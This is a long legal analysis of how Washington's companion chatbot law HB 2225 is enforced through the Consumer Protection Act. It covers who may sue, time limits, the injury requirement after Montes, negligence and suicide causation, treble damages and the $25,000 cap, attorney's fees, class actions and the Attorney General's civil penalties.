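The plaintiff does not have to be the person who used the chatbot. In *Panag v. Farmers Insurance Company of Washington* (2009), a collection agency had sent two drivers official-looking notices demanding more than $6,000 each on behalf of insurance companies. The agency argued that only consumers, or people in a business relationship with the defendant, could bring CPA claims. The Washington Supreme Court refused to add this requirement, which it called a "sixth element". Anyone whose business or property is harmed by a violation can therefore sue.

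A parent whose credit card pays for a child's use of the chatbot is not a "user" under the Act but has lost the money and can sue to recover it. The child may also have a claim, which a guardian would have to bring on the child's behalf. Each plaintiff needs a loss of their own, so a parent who is distressed about a child's attachment to a chatbot but has spent nothing because of it has no claim.

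Competitors can sue as well. *Panag* cites a case in which the retailer Nordstrom brought a CPA claim over another business's use of its trade name, although the two had no dealings. A rival chatbot company would not have to show that it was a customer of the company it sued, but it would still have to prove that the violation caused it to lose business.

Professionals and local governments might also be able to sue. *Panag* also relies on a case in which a doctor sued a drug company for failing to warn of a drug's dangers, after a lawsuit over a prescription the doctor had written. A counsellor who recommended a companion app and then lost clients over it might make a comparable claim. RCW 19.86.090 defines "person" to include counties, cities and the state's other political subdivisions. A school district that spent money dealing with a chatbot's effects could therefore try to sue, although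 it would need to trace the spending to particular violations.

A plaintiff can file in superior court, the state's general trial court, for damages, an injunction or both. District court, which handles smaller cases, can award damages up to its usual limit, plus costs and attorney's fees. It may suit a subscriber who wants money back, but RCW 19.86.090 provides for injunctions only in superior court. The injury requirement also applies to injunctions, so a user who has lost nothing cannot sue privately just to make an operator add missing notices.

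Larger cases may end up in federal court. *Wright* and *Montes* were both proposed class actions there, and in each the court sent an unsettled question of Washington law to the state Supreme Court. The first authoritative ruling on what HB 2225 means could come the same way, perhaps before any trial.

### Time limits

Under RCW 19.86.120, a plaintiff has four years to sue for damages after the claim accrues, which normally cannot happen before an injury. Washington courts have sometimes started the four years only when the plaintiff could reasonably have discovered the facts, which could matter if a violation is visible only in a company's internal records. The period pauses during most Attorney General suits over the same conduct, but not during those that only seek penalties for violating an injunction.

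The period for negligence and fraud claims is three years, according to Perkins Coie's *Business Torts* (2023), a law firm's guide. A plaintiff who combines those claims with a CPA claim should meet the three-year deadline. Someone who files in the fourth year may have only the CPA claim left and be unable to recover for emotional harm. The guide also says that the four-year limit generally does not apply when the Attorney General sues on behalf of residents.

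The deadline for minors is less clear. Washington's general tolling rule, RCW 4.16.190, stops the clock for a person who is under 18 when the claim accrues. But it applies to actions mentioned in its own chapter, the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 4.16 RCW*, and the CPA's time limit is in a different chapter, so an operator could argue that the rule does not apply to CPA claims. Suppose a fourteen-year-old loses money in March 2027 and turns 18 in June 2030. The deadline would be June 2034 with tolling, but March 2031 without it, less than a year after the user became an adult. The safe course is to file within the ordinary four years. A child's age does not extend the deadline for a parent's own claim.

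### Conduct before and after January 1, 2027

A plaintiff needs a violation that happened on or after January 1, 2027, when the Act takes effect, even if the user's relationship with the chatbot began long before. The 2009 amendment to RCW 19.86.090 specified that it applied to causes of action that accrued on or after a certain date. HB 2225 has only an effective date, but Washington courts presume that new statutes apply to future conduct unless the legislature indicates otherwise.

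For continuing services, the date of each payment will matter. If someone bought a year's subscription in November 2026, the operator's failure to give notice in February 2027 cannot have caused that purchase. If the subscription renews in March 2027, the user can argue that a proper notice in February would have led them to cancel. Chat logs from 2026 may still be useful evidence, for instance that the operator already knew its chatbot claimed to be human.

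Earlier conduct can still support an ordinary CPA claim. A chatbot that told users in 2026 that it was human may well have had the capacity to deceive the public. The plaintiff would have to prove the first three elements without Section 6, and would still have to prove injury and causation. Pleading an ordinary claim in the alternative also makes sense for later conduct, in case the court decides that the product is not a companion chatbot.

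### How the private right survived

On January 23, 2026, Representative Barnard proposed committee amendment 159, which would have let only the Attorney General sue, according to Citizen Portal's machine-written summary. Barnard argued that it would prevent many low-merit lawsuits that could burden the courts, while the Attorney General would still hold companies accountable. The committee rejected the amendment on a voice vote, then advanced the bill 7–3, with three members excused. The Washington State Legislature's official *Committee Documents* page (2026) confirms that the bill was on the committee's agenda for executive session that day.

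Barnard offered three more amendments on the House floor in February. The House adopted one and rejected another, and Barnard withdrew the third. The adopted amendment did not remove the private right, and Barnard voted for the bill in February and again on final passage in March, according to FastDemocracy.

Industry groups continued to object, but not very forcefully. Citizen Portal's *Washington committee hears experts and students on bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that at a February 20 hearing on the Senate bill, Rose Feliciano of the trade group TechNet said the group would not oppose the bill but its members had concerns about private suits. Aodhan Downey of CCIA told Sanford that the private right would expose developers to liability "they probably aren't comfortable with". In its January letter, CCIA had argued that CPA enforcement of vague duties could lead to frivolous litigation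 and keep companies, especially small ones, from offering chatbots in Washington. The final Act contains the enforcement wording quoted in that letter.

Supporters of private suits argued that the state could not enforce the law alone. According to The Nexus of Privacy, Jon Pincus objected to the amendment partly because the Attorney General's budget was tight, and he cited another witness, Katy Ruckle, who had called private suits vital to strong enforcement. At the February hearing, Alice Palasari of the Attorney General's Office said that the office's CPA enforcement is limited to cases that affect the public interest. That would leave out some individual complaints even if the office had enough money. The CPA originally gave enforcement to the Attorney General. The legislature added private suits in 1970, apparently in response to a growing need for enforcement, according to Brachtenbach's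 history in *Hangman Ridge*.

The fear of weak lawsuits has some basis. RCW 19.86.090 awards attorney's fees to successful plaintiffs but not to successful defendants, so an operator that defeats a poor claim still pays its own lawyers. Vague terms such as "excessive praise" may also make it harder to end a case early. But the injury and causation requirements already block many of the suits Barnard worried about. In *Montes*, the federal trial judge dismissed the complaint before trial because the plaintiff had not alleged an economic injury. HB 2225 also lacks the fixed damages that made Wright's claim over a single text message worth bringing.

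The budget argument is harder to answer, since the amendment would have left many small losses without a practical remedy. But private suits cannot fully make up for a shortage of state lawyers, because only the state can bring some cases. As *Montes* confirms, the Attorney General does not have to prove injury or causation. If a chatbot manipulates a teenager who never spends any money, the state can sue but the family cannot use the CPA.

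## Showing a loss of money or property

The requirement to show injury to business or property will probably decide more private cases under the Act than any other element. Chat logs and company records can help prove that an operator broke the Act, but a plaintiff whose only harm is distress still has no economic loss.

Many people the Act is meant to protect will have trouble showing such a loss. In Section 1, the Legislature says it is worried about emotional dependency, sexually explicit material, and chatbots that reinforce thoughts of self-harm or suicide. It also wants chatbots to uphold users' "dignity" and "psychological safety". None of these concerns is about business or property. Of the eight manipulative techniques in Section 4, only the last, soliciting gifts and purchases, is directly about money.

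### What counts as business or property

The CPA does not define "business or property." In *Ambach v. French* (2009), the Washington Supreme Court used a legal dictionary that defines business as a commercial enterprise or a regular occupation, and property as the right to possess, use and enjoy a particular thing. The court added that property does not seem to include rights to one's own body.

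A small loss is enough to prove an injury. In *Panag*, the case about misleading collection notices, the Washington Supreme Court gave examples of such losses from earlier decisions, including a delayed refund, damage to a professional's reputation, and the cost of driving to a shop because of a false advertisement. The plaintiff can prove an injury without putting a figure on the loss, but a claim for actual damages requires an amount.

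*Panag* also allows people to count money they spent investigating a misleading statement. Paying a lawyer to explain a misleading notice is an injury, but paying one to bring the CPA claim is not. If a chatbot claims to be human and a doubtful user pays $30 for a background check on the supposed person, the $30 should count, even if the user never paid for the chatbot.

*Frias v. Asset Foreclosure Services, Inc.*, a 2014 Washington Supreme Court decision about a homeowner facing foreclosure, shows the limits. Florence Frias said her bank had sent nobody to one mediation session and had come unprepared to the next. The court held that her expenses for the extra sessions could be an injury, as could the cost of investigating fees she had not yet paid. But she could not recover for her emotional distress or its physical symptoms.

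### When the loss follows from a personal injury

The CPA does not cover the costs of a personal injury either. Teresa Ambach had shoulder surgery, developed a staph infection and needed further operations. She sued the surgeon for negligence and under the CPA, seeking the extra cost of surgery over more conservative treatment. The Washington Supreme Court rejected the CPA claim because it could not separate her financial loss from her personal injury. The trial judge had warned that allowing such claims would let nearly every malpractice plaintiff sue under the CPA.

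A plaintiff with a personal injury can still recover money lost in another way. Elvira Williams paid $4,600 for a facelift and liposuction after seeing advertisements for a quick, minor procedure. The facelift turned out to be traditional surgery, and it left her with a numb cheek and deformed earlobes. A jury rejected her negligence claim, but in *Williams v. Lifestyle Lift Holdings, Inc.* (2013), the state Court of Appeals held that a jury could still find that the price she paid was a consumer injury. That loss was separate from the physical injuries the surgery had allegedly caused, because the advertising had led her to spend the money.

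A chatbot user who becomes depressed could make the same distinction. The user might recover a subscription fee paid because of a deceptive message, but not the cost of treating the depression. The operator would reply that a single conversation led to both. It could quote *Ambach*, as reproduced in Lewis Brisbois' *Washington Supreme Court Expands Scope of Consumer Protection Act*, on plaintiffs "both physically and economically injured by one act". The plaintiff should therefore link each payment to the message that prompted it.

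Medical bills can count as a loss when the defendant owed the plaintiff the money to pay them. According to Justia's summary of *Peoples v. United Servs. Auto. Ass'n*, the Washington Supreme Court decided in 2019 that insurers injure customers' property when they wrongly withhold benefits, and that customers could recover medical expenses their policies should have covered. Few chatbot users will be able to use this rule, because operators do not normally promise to pay for users' medical care.

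### Whether paying is itself a loss

Many subscribers will argue that they would not have paid if the operator had obeyed the law. The Washington Supreme Court rejected a similar argument on April 2, 2026, nine days after Governor Ferguson signed HB 2225.

Shawnna Montes bought leggings for $6 from the clothing retailer Aéropostale, which advertised a regular price of $12.50. She alleged that the retailer had hardly ever charged $12.50, and that she would not have bought the leggings if she had known this. The Washington Supreme Court assumed her allegations were true but held 6–3 that she had not alleged an injury to her business or property (Perkins Coie, *Reference Pricing Not Actionable Under Washington Law Per State Supreme Court Decision*).

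Justice Gordon McCloud reasoned that Montes had received the leggings she wanted at the price she agreed to pay, and that losing a bargain was a disappointment, not an economic loss. Montes also argued that false discounts had raised demand and therefore the price, but she had conceded that the leggings were worth between $5 and $6. The result could have been different if the leggings had been "objectively different from or less valuable than" what Aéropostale advertised. The opinion gives *Williams* as an example of this kind of loss.

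Under the Washington Supreme Court's majority opinion, an injury can be hard to quantify precisely, as long as it is economic. Morgan Lewis' summary of the decision, *Washington State Supreme Court Clarifies Injury Plaintiffs Must Show* (2026), makes the rule sound stricter by saying that plaintiffs need a "quantifiable" economic injury. The dissent, not the majority, described the rule as limited to quantifiable injuries.

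The effect of *Montes* depends on which of the Act's duties the operator violated. A chatbot that claims to be human misdescribes the service itself, because talking to software is objectively different from talking to a person. A user who paid for that conversation has a good argument that they did not get what the operator was selling. But if the operator only failed to repeat a notice, a user who already knew they were talking to software got the service they expected.

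A missing self-harm protocol is harder to classify. If an operator advertises a protocol it does not run, its customers pay for a safeguard they do not get, which resembles the false description in *Williams*. If the operator never mentioned safety, a subscriber could argue that the chatbot was worth less without the protocol, perhaps by comparing its price with that of safer products. She could also argue that it was worth nothing because Section 5 made it illegal to offer, but a court may hesitate to call a service worthless if she used it happily for months.

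The plaintiff can also try to limit *Montes* to its facts. The court was discussing false price histories for "fungible" (interchangeable) goods, such as two identical pairs of leggings. A companion chatbot that has spent a year learning about one user is not obviously interchangeable with another. This argument alone does not prove a loss, however. The plaintiff still needs evidence that the service differed from the operator's description or was worth less than its price.

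### The argument for reading the law generously

The legislature told courts to construe the CPA liberally, and plaintiffs will argue that a narrow view of injury defeats the purpose of HB 2225. In *Panag*, the Washington Supreme Court relied on that instruction when it refused to limit CPA suits to consumers. Dissenting in *Montes*, Chief Justice Stephens also relied on it to argue that a deceptive seller injures buyers by getting them to spend money they would have kept or spent elsewhere. Oregon's Supreme Court had accepted a similar theory in 2023 under its own consumer law.

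The *Montes* majority answered that a liberal reading must still follow the words of the statute. Even the dissent's approach would not help a user whose only harm is distress, because Stephens agreed that personal injury and mental distress are not injuries to business or property. Section 6 of HB 2225 leaves the wording of RCW 19.86.090 unchanged. The Act's rules on emotional harm still have a purpose under this reading, because the Attorney General can enforce them without proving an injury.

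Plaintiffs have a better argument when an emotional or physical injury has cost them money. The federal racketeering law, RICO, also lets people sue if they are injured in their "business or property". In *Medical Marijuana, Inc. v. Horn* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that RICO does not exclude business or property losses just because they resulted from a personal injury. Douglas Horn, a truck driver, had lost his job after a drug test detected THC, the psychoactive compound in cannabis. He blamed the result on a hemp product advertised as THC-free.

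*Horn* conflicts with the reasoning in *Ambach*, and a footnote in *Montes* calls federal RICO cases "particularly persuasive" for interpreting the CPA. A plaintiff could therefore ask the Washington Supreme Court to reconsider *Ambach*. But federal decisions about a different statute don't bind that court, and the *Montes* majority cited *Ambach* with approval a year after *Horn*. Lower courts in Washington must follow *Ambach* until the justices change the rule.

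### Five plaintiffs

The table assumes that the operator violated the Act and that the plaintiff can prove causation.

| Plaintiff | Main loss | Claim under the CPA |
|---|---|---|
| Adult subscriber | Subscription fees | Strong if the chatbot claimed to be human; contested if it lacked a protocol; weak if it only missed notices |
| User of a free service | Usually none | Barred unless the violation cost the user money |
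| Parent charged for a child's purchases | The charges | Strong |
| User with therapy bills | Treatment costs and lost wages | Barred for those losses; fees paid to the operator may be recoverable |
| Family of a user who died | Funeral costs, lost support and grief | Barred for those losses |

Suppose a man pays $20 a month for eight months because a chatbot told him that a woman named Anna was typing its replies. He has lost $160 on something objectively different from what the chatbot described. If he knew all along that Anna was software and complains only about missing notices, he will have trouble distinguishing his case from *Montes*. In either case, he should ask for a refund as soon as he discovers the problem. Gordon McCloud noted that Montes had not alleged that she tried to return the leggings, and a refused refund would remove that weakness from his case, though it would not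 prove his loss.

A woman who spends every evening with a free chatbot may lose sleep and friends without losing any property. Wasted time can qualify only if it costs the user income from a business. In *Panag*, a landscaper lost profits because he had to leave work to deal with collection notices. A self-employed user could make a similar claim, but would need to show that the violation took time away from the business. *Ambach* would be an obstacle to a claim for income lost because the user was too depressed to work.

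She might also argue that the personal data she gave in exchange for the service counts as lost property. That argument is uncertain because she still has the information and can use it, even though the operator has a copy. Her claim would be stronger if she could show that she lost the data's market value or spent money dealing with its misuse.

Suppose a chatbot tells a thirteen-year-old that their friendship will end unless she buys more credits, and she charges $180 to her father's card. He has lost $180 and received nothing. The operator may cite *Montes* and argue that the girl received the credits she bought. But the father never chose to buy them, and *Montes* was about a misleading price, not emotional pressure on a child. His case is stronger still if the friendship would have continued without the purchase. A later refund would reduce his damages, but the delay could still count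 as an injury under the cases cited in *Panag*.

If a college student becomes dependent on a companion chatbot, develops severe anxiety, and spends $4,000 on therapy, the CPA does not cover the bills. They are financial consequences of a personal injury, which *Frias* expressly excludes. The student could cite *Horn* to ask for a change in the law. In the meantime, the student could seek a refund of fees paid to the operator, if a violation caused those payments.

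When a user dies by suicide, the family's funeral costs and lost support follow from a personal injury, and their grief is not an economic loss. The user's estate might have a claim for money the user spent because of a violation, but that could be a few hundred dollars. Any substantial compensation for the death has to come from tort law, which covers negligence, product liability and wrongful death.

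### Claims for bodily and emotional harm

A negligence plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The injury can be physical or psychological, and the damages can include medical bills and lost wages. Even a plaintiff who wins normally pays their own lawyer.

Suicide cases used to face an additional obstacle. In a 1930 case about a man who killed himself after a taxi hit him, the Washington Supreme Court treated suicide as the victim's own act, so the person who caused the injury was generally not liable for it. The main exceptions were for delirium and uncontrollable impulses.

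The court, in an opinion by Justice Whitener, declined to apply that rule in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026). Four people aged 17 to 27 had died after taking a poisonous chemical they bought on Amazon. Their families alleged that parents had told the company about such deaths as early as 2018, and that it kept selling the chemical and recommended other products that could help someone use it for suicide. The court held that suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation, and that a jury should decide whether the deaths were foreseeable. It drew on a 1971 decision that a hospital had to take precautions because it knew a patient was suicidal.

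A chatbot operator may have much more specific knowledge than Amazon allegedly had, because users can tell the chatbot that they want to die. An operator whose system flagged those messages will find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. But causation may be harder to prove than in *Scott*, because Amazon sold the means of suicide and a chatbot usually provides only conversation. *Scott* was also an early ruling that let the families' lawsuits continue, and it did not find Amazon liable.

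Two justices would have gone further. Justice González wrote that recommending the products together online was no different from putting them on the same shelf, and that a jury could find Amazon's conduct reckless or intentional. Justice Mungia wanted to overturn the old suicide rule completely and apply the state's ordinary system for dividing fault. Neither opinion is binding, but both give plaintiffs useful arguments against companies whose software interacts with vulnerable people.

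Three weeks later, in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit applied *Scott* to lawsuits by two more families and also revived their claims for negligent infliction of emotional distress. The decision is not precedent. Washington courts also require medical evidence of objective symptoms for this kind of claim. The student with severe anxiety might meet that requirement, but someone who was only upset to learn that a friend was a chatbot would not.

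The plaintiff may also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Washington's product liability act replaces ordinary negligence claims about harm from products, but it defines a product as an "object", and it is unsettled whether that includes software. A careful plaintiff will plead both product liability and ordinary negligence. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the families suing Amazon did not have to prove a defect, but the section it applied covers sellers that did not make the product. If a chatbot is a product, a company that built its own chatbot would count as a manufacturer, and the plaintiff would have to show that the chatbot's design or warnings were not reasonably safe.

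HB 2225 can help prove the breach. Under RCW 5.40.050, a jury may treat the violation of a statute as evidence of negligence, but a violation does not establish negligence by itself except in a few cases, such as drunk driving. Courts generally ask whether the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. In Section 1, the legislature named suicide and self-harm as risks and said it wanted safeguards to detect and respond to them. These findings could strengthen a negligence case, though they do little for a CPA plaintiff.

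Some violations will be better evidence than others. If a suicidal user died after receiving no referral from an operator that had no protocol, the violation directly concerns the danger that led to the death. A missed three-hour notice is much less closely connected to that danger. An adult generally cannot rely on a breach of Section 4, which protects minors.

The phrase "for the purpose of applying the consumer protection act" in Section 6 limits only that section, not the duties in Sections 3 to 5, and RCW 5.40.050 applies to statutory duties in general. An operator might still object that the phrase makes violations relevant only to consumer protection claims. The operator can also use its compliance with HB 2225 as evidence that it was careful, although a jury could decide that reasonable care required more.

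If a user dies, their personal representative brings the wrongful death claim for the relatives named in RCW 4.20.020, starting with a spouse or domestic partner and children. Parents may have their own claim under RCW 4.24.010, which allows compensation for the loss of a child's love and companionship. Both laws require proof of an underlying wrong, such as negligence. A family can combine these claims in one lawsuit with a CPA claim for money the user spent on the chatbot.

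## What a court can award to users and to the state

A user who wins a CPA claim recovers the money lost, and the judge may increase that sum. The Attorney General can seek refunds for users and a civil penalty for each violation. For an operator with many users, those penalties could far exceed any private award.

### Actual damages and trebling

The man who paid $160 because his chatbot told him that a woman was typing its replies could recover that sum as actual damages. Under RCW 19.86.090, the judge may then choose to raise the award to as much as three times that amount, or $480.

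Appeals courts seldom interfere with a trial judge's decision on whether to increase damages. In *Ethridge v. Hwang* (2001), the owner of a mobile home park had unreasonably turned away people who wanted to buy a tenant's home. The jury put the tenant's loss at $3,000, and the trial judge awarded $9,000 in increased damages. The owner argued that a larger award would serve no purpose, but the Washington Court of Appeals left the decision to the trial judge, who had heard the evidence. In another case, according to an opinion posted by Washington Courts, a trial judge declined to treble a CPA verdict of $537,612.

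A court cannot necessarily increase damages once for each violation. Cora Edmonds lost a $5,001 deposit on a house with a wet basement after her estate agency decided on its own that she had defaulted. The trial judge found two CPA violations and added $10,000 for each, the maximum at the time. In *Edmonds v. John L. Scott Real Estate, Inc* (1997), the Court of Appeals allowed only one increase because she had lost the deposit only once. A subscriber who lost a single month's fee would likewise get only one increase, even if the company had failed to give forty required notices.

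One federal order, available on Justia, assumes that each violation can add as much as $25,000. The court was deciding only whether the case involved enough money to be heard in federal court, and a published decision from a state appeals court is better authority on a Washington statute.

### Two readings of the $25,000 limit

Washington's legislature limited trebling by providing that "such increased damage award" for an unfair or deceptive act may not exceed $25,000. That limit could apply to the whole award after the increase, or only to the amount the judge adds.

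For a plaintiff who lost $10,000, full trebling would give $30,000. If the limit covers the whole award, the plaintiff gets at most $25,000. If it covers only the increase, the plaintiff can get all $30,000, because the $20,000 increase is below the limit.

| Actual loss | Most the plaintiff can get if the limit covers the whole award | Most the plaintiff can get if it covers only the increase |
|---|---|---|
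| $160 | $480 | $480 |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $10,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| $20,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| $80,000 | $80,000 | $105,000 |

The first reading fits the words slightly better, since an "increased damage award" sounds like an award that a judge has increased. But it has the odd result that a judge could add $15,000 to a $10,000 loss, only $5,000 to a $20,000 loss, and nothing to an $80,000 loss. The plaintiff would still recover the $80,000, because the limit does not apply to actual damages. Terms.Law's *Washington Consumer Protection Act Demand Letters* uses the $80,000 example and adds $25,000 to it. Beresford Law's *Washington's Unfair Business Practices Act* also describes the limit as "an additional $25,000".

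*Edmonds* supports the second reading. The limit was then $10,000, and the Court of Appeals left Edmonds with her $5,001 deposit plus another $10,000, which she could not have received if the limit had covered the whole award. But the judges did not discuss the point, and their opinion also describes the limit as a "maximum award of $10,000".

The legislature raised the limit to $25,000 in 2009. The staff report on that change, *SSB 5531* (2009), leaves unclear whether the limit applies to the increase from trebling or to the total damages. It calls trebling "additional damages", which suggests a limit on the increase, but then describes the new limit as "up to $25,000 in damages".

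Federal courts have mostly mentioned the limit when deciding whether a case meets the $75,000 minimum for many federal suits. In *Hazzard et al v. Union Bankers Insurance Company*, a 2014 order, Judge Lasnik counted a maximum of $25,000 under the CPA for a couple claiming $10,400 in insurance benefits. That fits the first reading, but the figure came from the insurer's calculation. In *Mohler et al v. Nationwide General Insurance Company*, the court rejected a proposed increase of $49,390.66 in a footnote because treble damages "are capped at $25,000", which fits either reading.

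The second reading is probably right, because the result in *Edmonds* depends on it. The two readings lead to the same award for any loss up to about $8,333, so few chatbot users will need to argue about it. The difference could matter to a parent whose child ran up a very large bill, or to a competitor that lost customers.

An operator may also try to limit damages in its terms of service, for example to the last month's fee. A storage company that auctioned a customer's belongings too early had a rental agreement that limited damages to $5,000. According to Kyle Riley's *Washington Case Law Update*, the Court of Appeals held in 2017 that a clause violates public policy if it seriously impairs a private CPA claim. The customer had claimed more than $1.5 million, so the clause would have removed nearly all of his claim. An operator could try to distinguish that case if its own clause still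 let users recover what they had paid.

### Injunctions and attorney's fees

A private plaintiff can ask the superior court to stop further violations, for instance by ordering the operator to show the three-hour notice or to stop offering the chatbot until it has a self-harm protocol. A small loss is enough to sue, so someone who lost $20 could obtain an order that protects every user in the state.

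The fee award makes a suit over a small loss possible. Under RCW 19.86.090, an operator that loses pays the user's reasonable attorney's fee, based on the work the case needed. Without that award, a lawyer working for a third of the recovery would earn only $120 on a $120 loss, even if a judge trebled the damages.

Washington courts calculate attorney fees by starting with the "lodestar", which is a reasonable number of hours multiplied by a reasonable hourly rate. They can adjust it for the risk that the lawyer would have earned nothing and, in exceptional cases, for the quality of the work. Edmonds asked for $70,400, and the trial judge awarded $36,877.50 by doubling her fees up to the end of an earlier arbitration. The Court of Appeals ordered a new calculation because doubling an earlier bill is not the lodestar method. In *Ethridge*, the trial judge began with $39,585 and added 25% for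 the risk, difficulty and quality of the work. The $49,481.25 total was more than sixteen times the tenant's $3,000 loss.

The gap between attorney's fees and damages can be much wider. Raymond and Lisa Banuelos sued a Hertz car dealer that had not returned their down payment and trade-in within three days. The trial court awarded them $4.27 in damages, $12.81 in trebled damages and $90,125 in attorney's fees, according to Leagle. Hertz appealed. Fees this large are not assured, since *Ethridge* repeats the rule that a fee must be reasonable in relation to the results obtained. But an operator that fights a $160 claim to trial may owe far more for the other side's lawyer than for the claim itself, which is a good reason to refund the money early.

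Fees also matter when the plaintiff has a large claim outside the CPA. The tenant in *Ethridge* won $10,000 for pain and suffering on a separate tort claim, which normally carries no fee award. The trial judge did not separate the hours spent on each claim, and the Court of Appeals agreed this was unnecessary because the claims all rested on the same facts. A family suing a chatbot company for negligence and for a child's purchases would ask for the same treatment. The operator could answer that weeks spent on the cause of a suicide attempt had little to do with a $180 purchase, and a judge might well make the family's lawyers divide their hours.

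### A class of 50,000 subscribers

A class action lets one plaintiff sue for many people with the same complaint. Suppose 50,000 Washington subscribers each paid $120 in a year for a companion chatbot that broke the Act. The value of their case depends on how much of the $120 each of them lost:

- Full refunds would come to $6 million. The class would have to show that the subscription was worth nothing to its members, or that they would not have bought it and can count the whole price as a loss.
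- If the violation made the service worth 10% less than its price, each subscriber lost $12, and the class lost $600,000.
- Trebling would raise those totals to $18 million and $1.8 million. Each person's award would stay far below $25,000, so the limit would make no difference if the court applied it to each subscriber separately.

The 10% theory is easier to reconcile with the *Montes* decision on the price of leggings, but it requires evidence that the percentage is right. Morgan Lewis advises companies to challenge whether anyone can reliably measure such a "price premium". Economists might compare the chatbot's price with the prices of similar services that followed the rules, but that would be difficult if the services also differed in their voices, memory and characters.

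The parties can also dispute the number of class members. In an insurance case reported in CAFA Law Blog's *Strembitskyy v. American Family Mutual Insurance Company* (2017), a sample of 77 policyholders had paid an average of $189.36 in deductibles, which they sought to recover. The sample also showed that 23% of the people on the insurer's list did not belong there. Multiplying the remaining 5,179 policyholders by the average gave $980,695.44. If a chatbot company's records showed that a quarter of the 50,000 subscribers had never used the service after the Act took effect, a similar correction would remove 12,500 people.

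These amounts also affect which court hears the case. Under the federal Class Action Fairness Act, a company can move many class actions to federal court if more than $5 million is at stake. The $6 million refund claim would exceed that amount. The 10% claim would fall well short even after trebling, unless lawyers' fees raised the total enough.

Washington's Act does not provide a fixed award for each class member. An award of $1,000 each would give the same class $50 million, more than eight times what the subscribers had paid, without anyone having to work out what the subscription was worth.

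### Fixed damages in California and Oregon

California's SB 243 sets a minimum award of $1,000 per violation. A person who suffers an "injury in fact" because an operator broke that law can recover that amount or actual damages, whichever is greater. Oregon's SB 1546 uses the same formula and takes effect on the same date as Washington's law, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

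The man who lost $160 would recover $1,000 for one proven violation under either formula, but between $160 and $480 in Washington. "Injury in fact" also covers more than "business or property", so a Californian whose only harm was distress could at least argue for the $1,000, while the same person in Washington would recover nothing under the CPA.

Awarding damages "per violation" can raise the total further. If 50,000 users each proved two violations, the fixed sums would come to $100 million. Operators in those states will therefore argue that a series of missed notices is a single violation.

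Washington's law allows private lawsuits but does not provide statutory damages. Neither Section 6 of the Act nor RCW 19.86.090 sets a fixed sum for users, and Pinto and Nalaschi correctly contrast Washington with Oregon on this point. Some descriptions of the law get this wrong. For example, Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, a law firm's guide for businesses, says that those breaking HB 2225 face "both statutory damages and a private right of action".

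Washington's credit reporting law, like its telephone solicitation statute, relies on the CPA but adds a fixed sum. A consumer who proves a wilful violation receives $1,000 as well as actual damages, according to FindLaw's *Application of consumer protection act*.

The mistake about HB 2225 may come from the CPA's civil penalties, which are fixed by law and apply to each violation. Private plaintiffs have tried to claim them. In *Hodgell v. Andersen Corporation* (2023), a man who said a spam email had promised him $150,000 also sought $7,500 per violation. The federal court observed that the CPA reserves those penalties for the Attorney General. A much older Washington appeals court decision, available on Go Syfert, had rejected private plaintiffs' request for the penalty, then $2,000.

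### What the Attorney General can do

The Attorney General can serve a civil investigative demand before deciding whether to sue. HOPB's *Washington Consumer Protection Act* lists the section on these demands, RCW 19.86.110, under a caption that mentions unauthorized disclosure of the material and modifying or canceling a demand. A company that thinks a demand for millions of chat logs is too broad can therefore challenge it without waiting for a lawsuit. A private plaintiff normally has to file a case, and keep it from being dismissed, before getting the same records.

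The state does not have to prove the injury that a private plaintiff must prove, so it can seek refunds for subscribers who would struggle to prove their own loss. It must still connect the money to the violation, and users of a free chatbot may have paid nothing.

In *State v. CLA Estate Services*, posted by Washington Courts, a company had misrepresented the benefits of living trusts and the reason for its agents' home visits. The trial court ordered it to repay all commissions from estate plans and annuities sold during those visits, and to pay the state's legal fees and penalties of $666 to $2,000 per violation. The court also issued an injunction. A similar order could require the operator with 50,000 subscribers to return the full $6 million if the state showed that the violation had brought in all of that revenue.

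When the state sues, the court may award legal fees to whichever side wins, unlike in a private suit. The state therefore risks paying an operator's legal fees if it brings a weak case.

The state also cannot recover damages for its own losses from an unfair or deceptive act, because RCW 19.86.090 lets it sue for such losses only under the CPA's antitrust sections. Counties and cities do not face that restriction, and a judge can triple their damages within the same $25,000 limit.

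The civil penalties in RCW 19.86.140 are:

- up to $7,500 for each unfair or deceptive act
- an "enhanced penalty" of $5,000 for unlawful practices that target or affect people because of characteristics such as age
- up to $125,000 for breaking an injunction

The first figure had been $2,000 since 1970. When the legislature passed the increase in 2021, the Washington State Attorney General's Office noted that only four states had lower penalties. The office must review the amounts every five years. Its next report is due by December 1, 2027, eleven months after the Act takes effect.

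The enhanced penalty could matter a great deal under Section 4, which protects minors. An operator that built a chatbot for teenagers and had it beg them not to log off would have trouble denying that it targeted people by age. The case is less clear if an operator's assistant for adults used the same technique with everyone, including users the operator knew were fifteen. The statute covers practices that "target or impact" a group, so the state could argue that intent is unnecessary. The operator would reply that the practice affected teenagers as users, not because of their age. The statute does not specify whether the $5,000 applies to each violation. If it does, the maximum for one violation rises to $12,500.

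The penalty for violating an injunction applies to any injunction issued under the CPA, which seems to include one that a user obtains in a private suit. However, only the Attorney General can petition for the penalty.

### Counting violations

The size of a civil penalty depends mostly on the number of violations, and HB 2225 does not explain how to count them. Suppose the operator with 50,000 Washington users never repeats the required notice, and each user has ten sessions a year, each lasting just over three hours. The table multiplies three possible counts by the current maximum and by $666, the lowest penalty in the *CLA* case.

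| What counts as one violation | Violations | At $7,500 each | At $666 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision not to repeat the notice | 1 | $7,500 | $666 |
| Each user affected | 50,000 | $375 million | $33.3 million |
| Each missed notice | 500,000 | $3.75 billion | $333 million |

The Act's wording gives the state a good argument for the last count, because Section 3 requires a notice "at least every three hours" and the operator fails to give one each time it is due. That does not make a $3.75 billion penalty likely, because $7,500 is the maximum for each violation. The statute sets no minimum, so a judge who accepts the highest count can still choose a very low amount per violation. The operator would also argue that a penalty hundreds of times larger than the $6 million it took in from these users is an unconstitutionally excessive fine.

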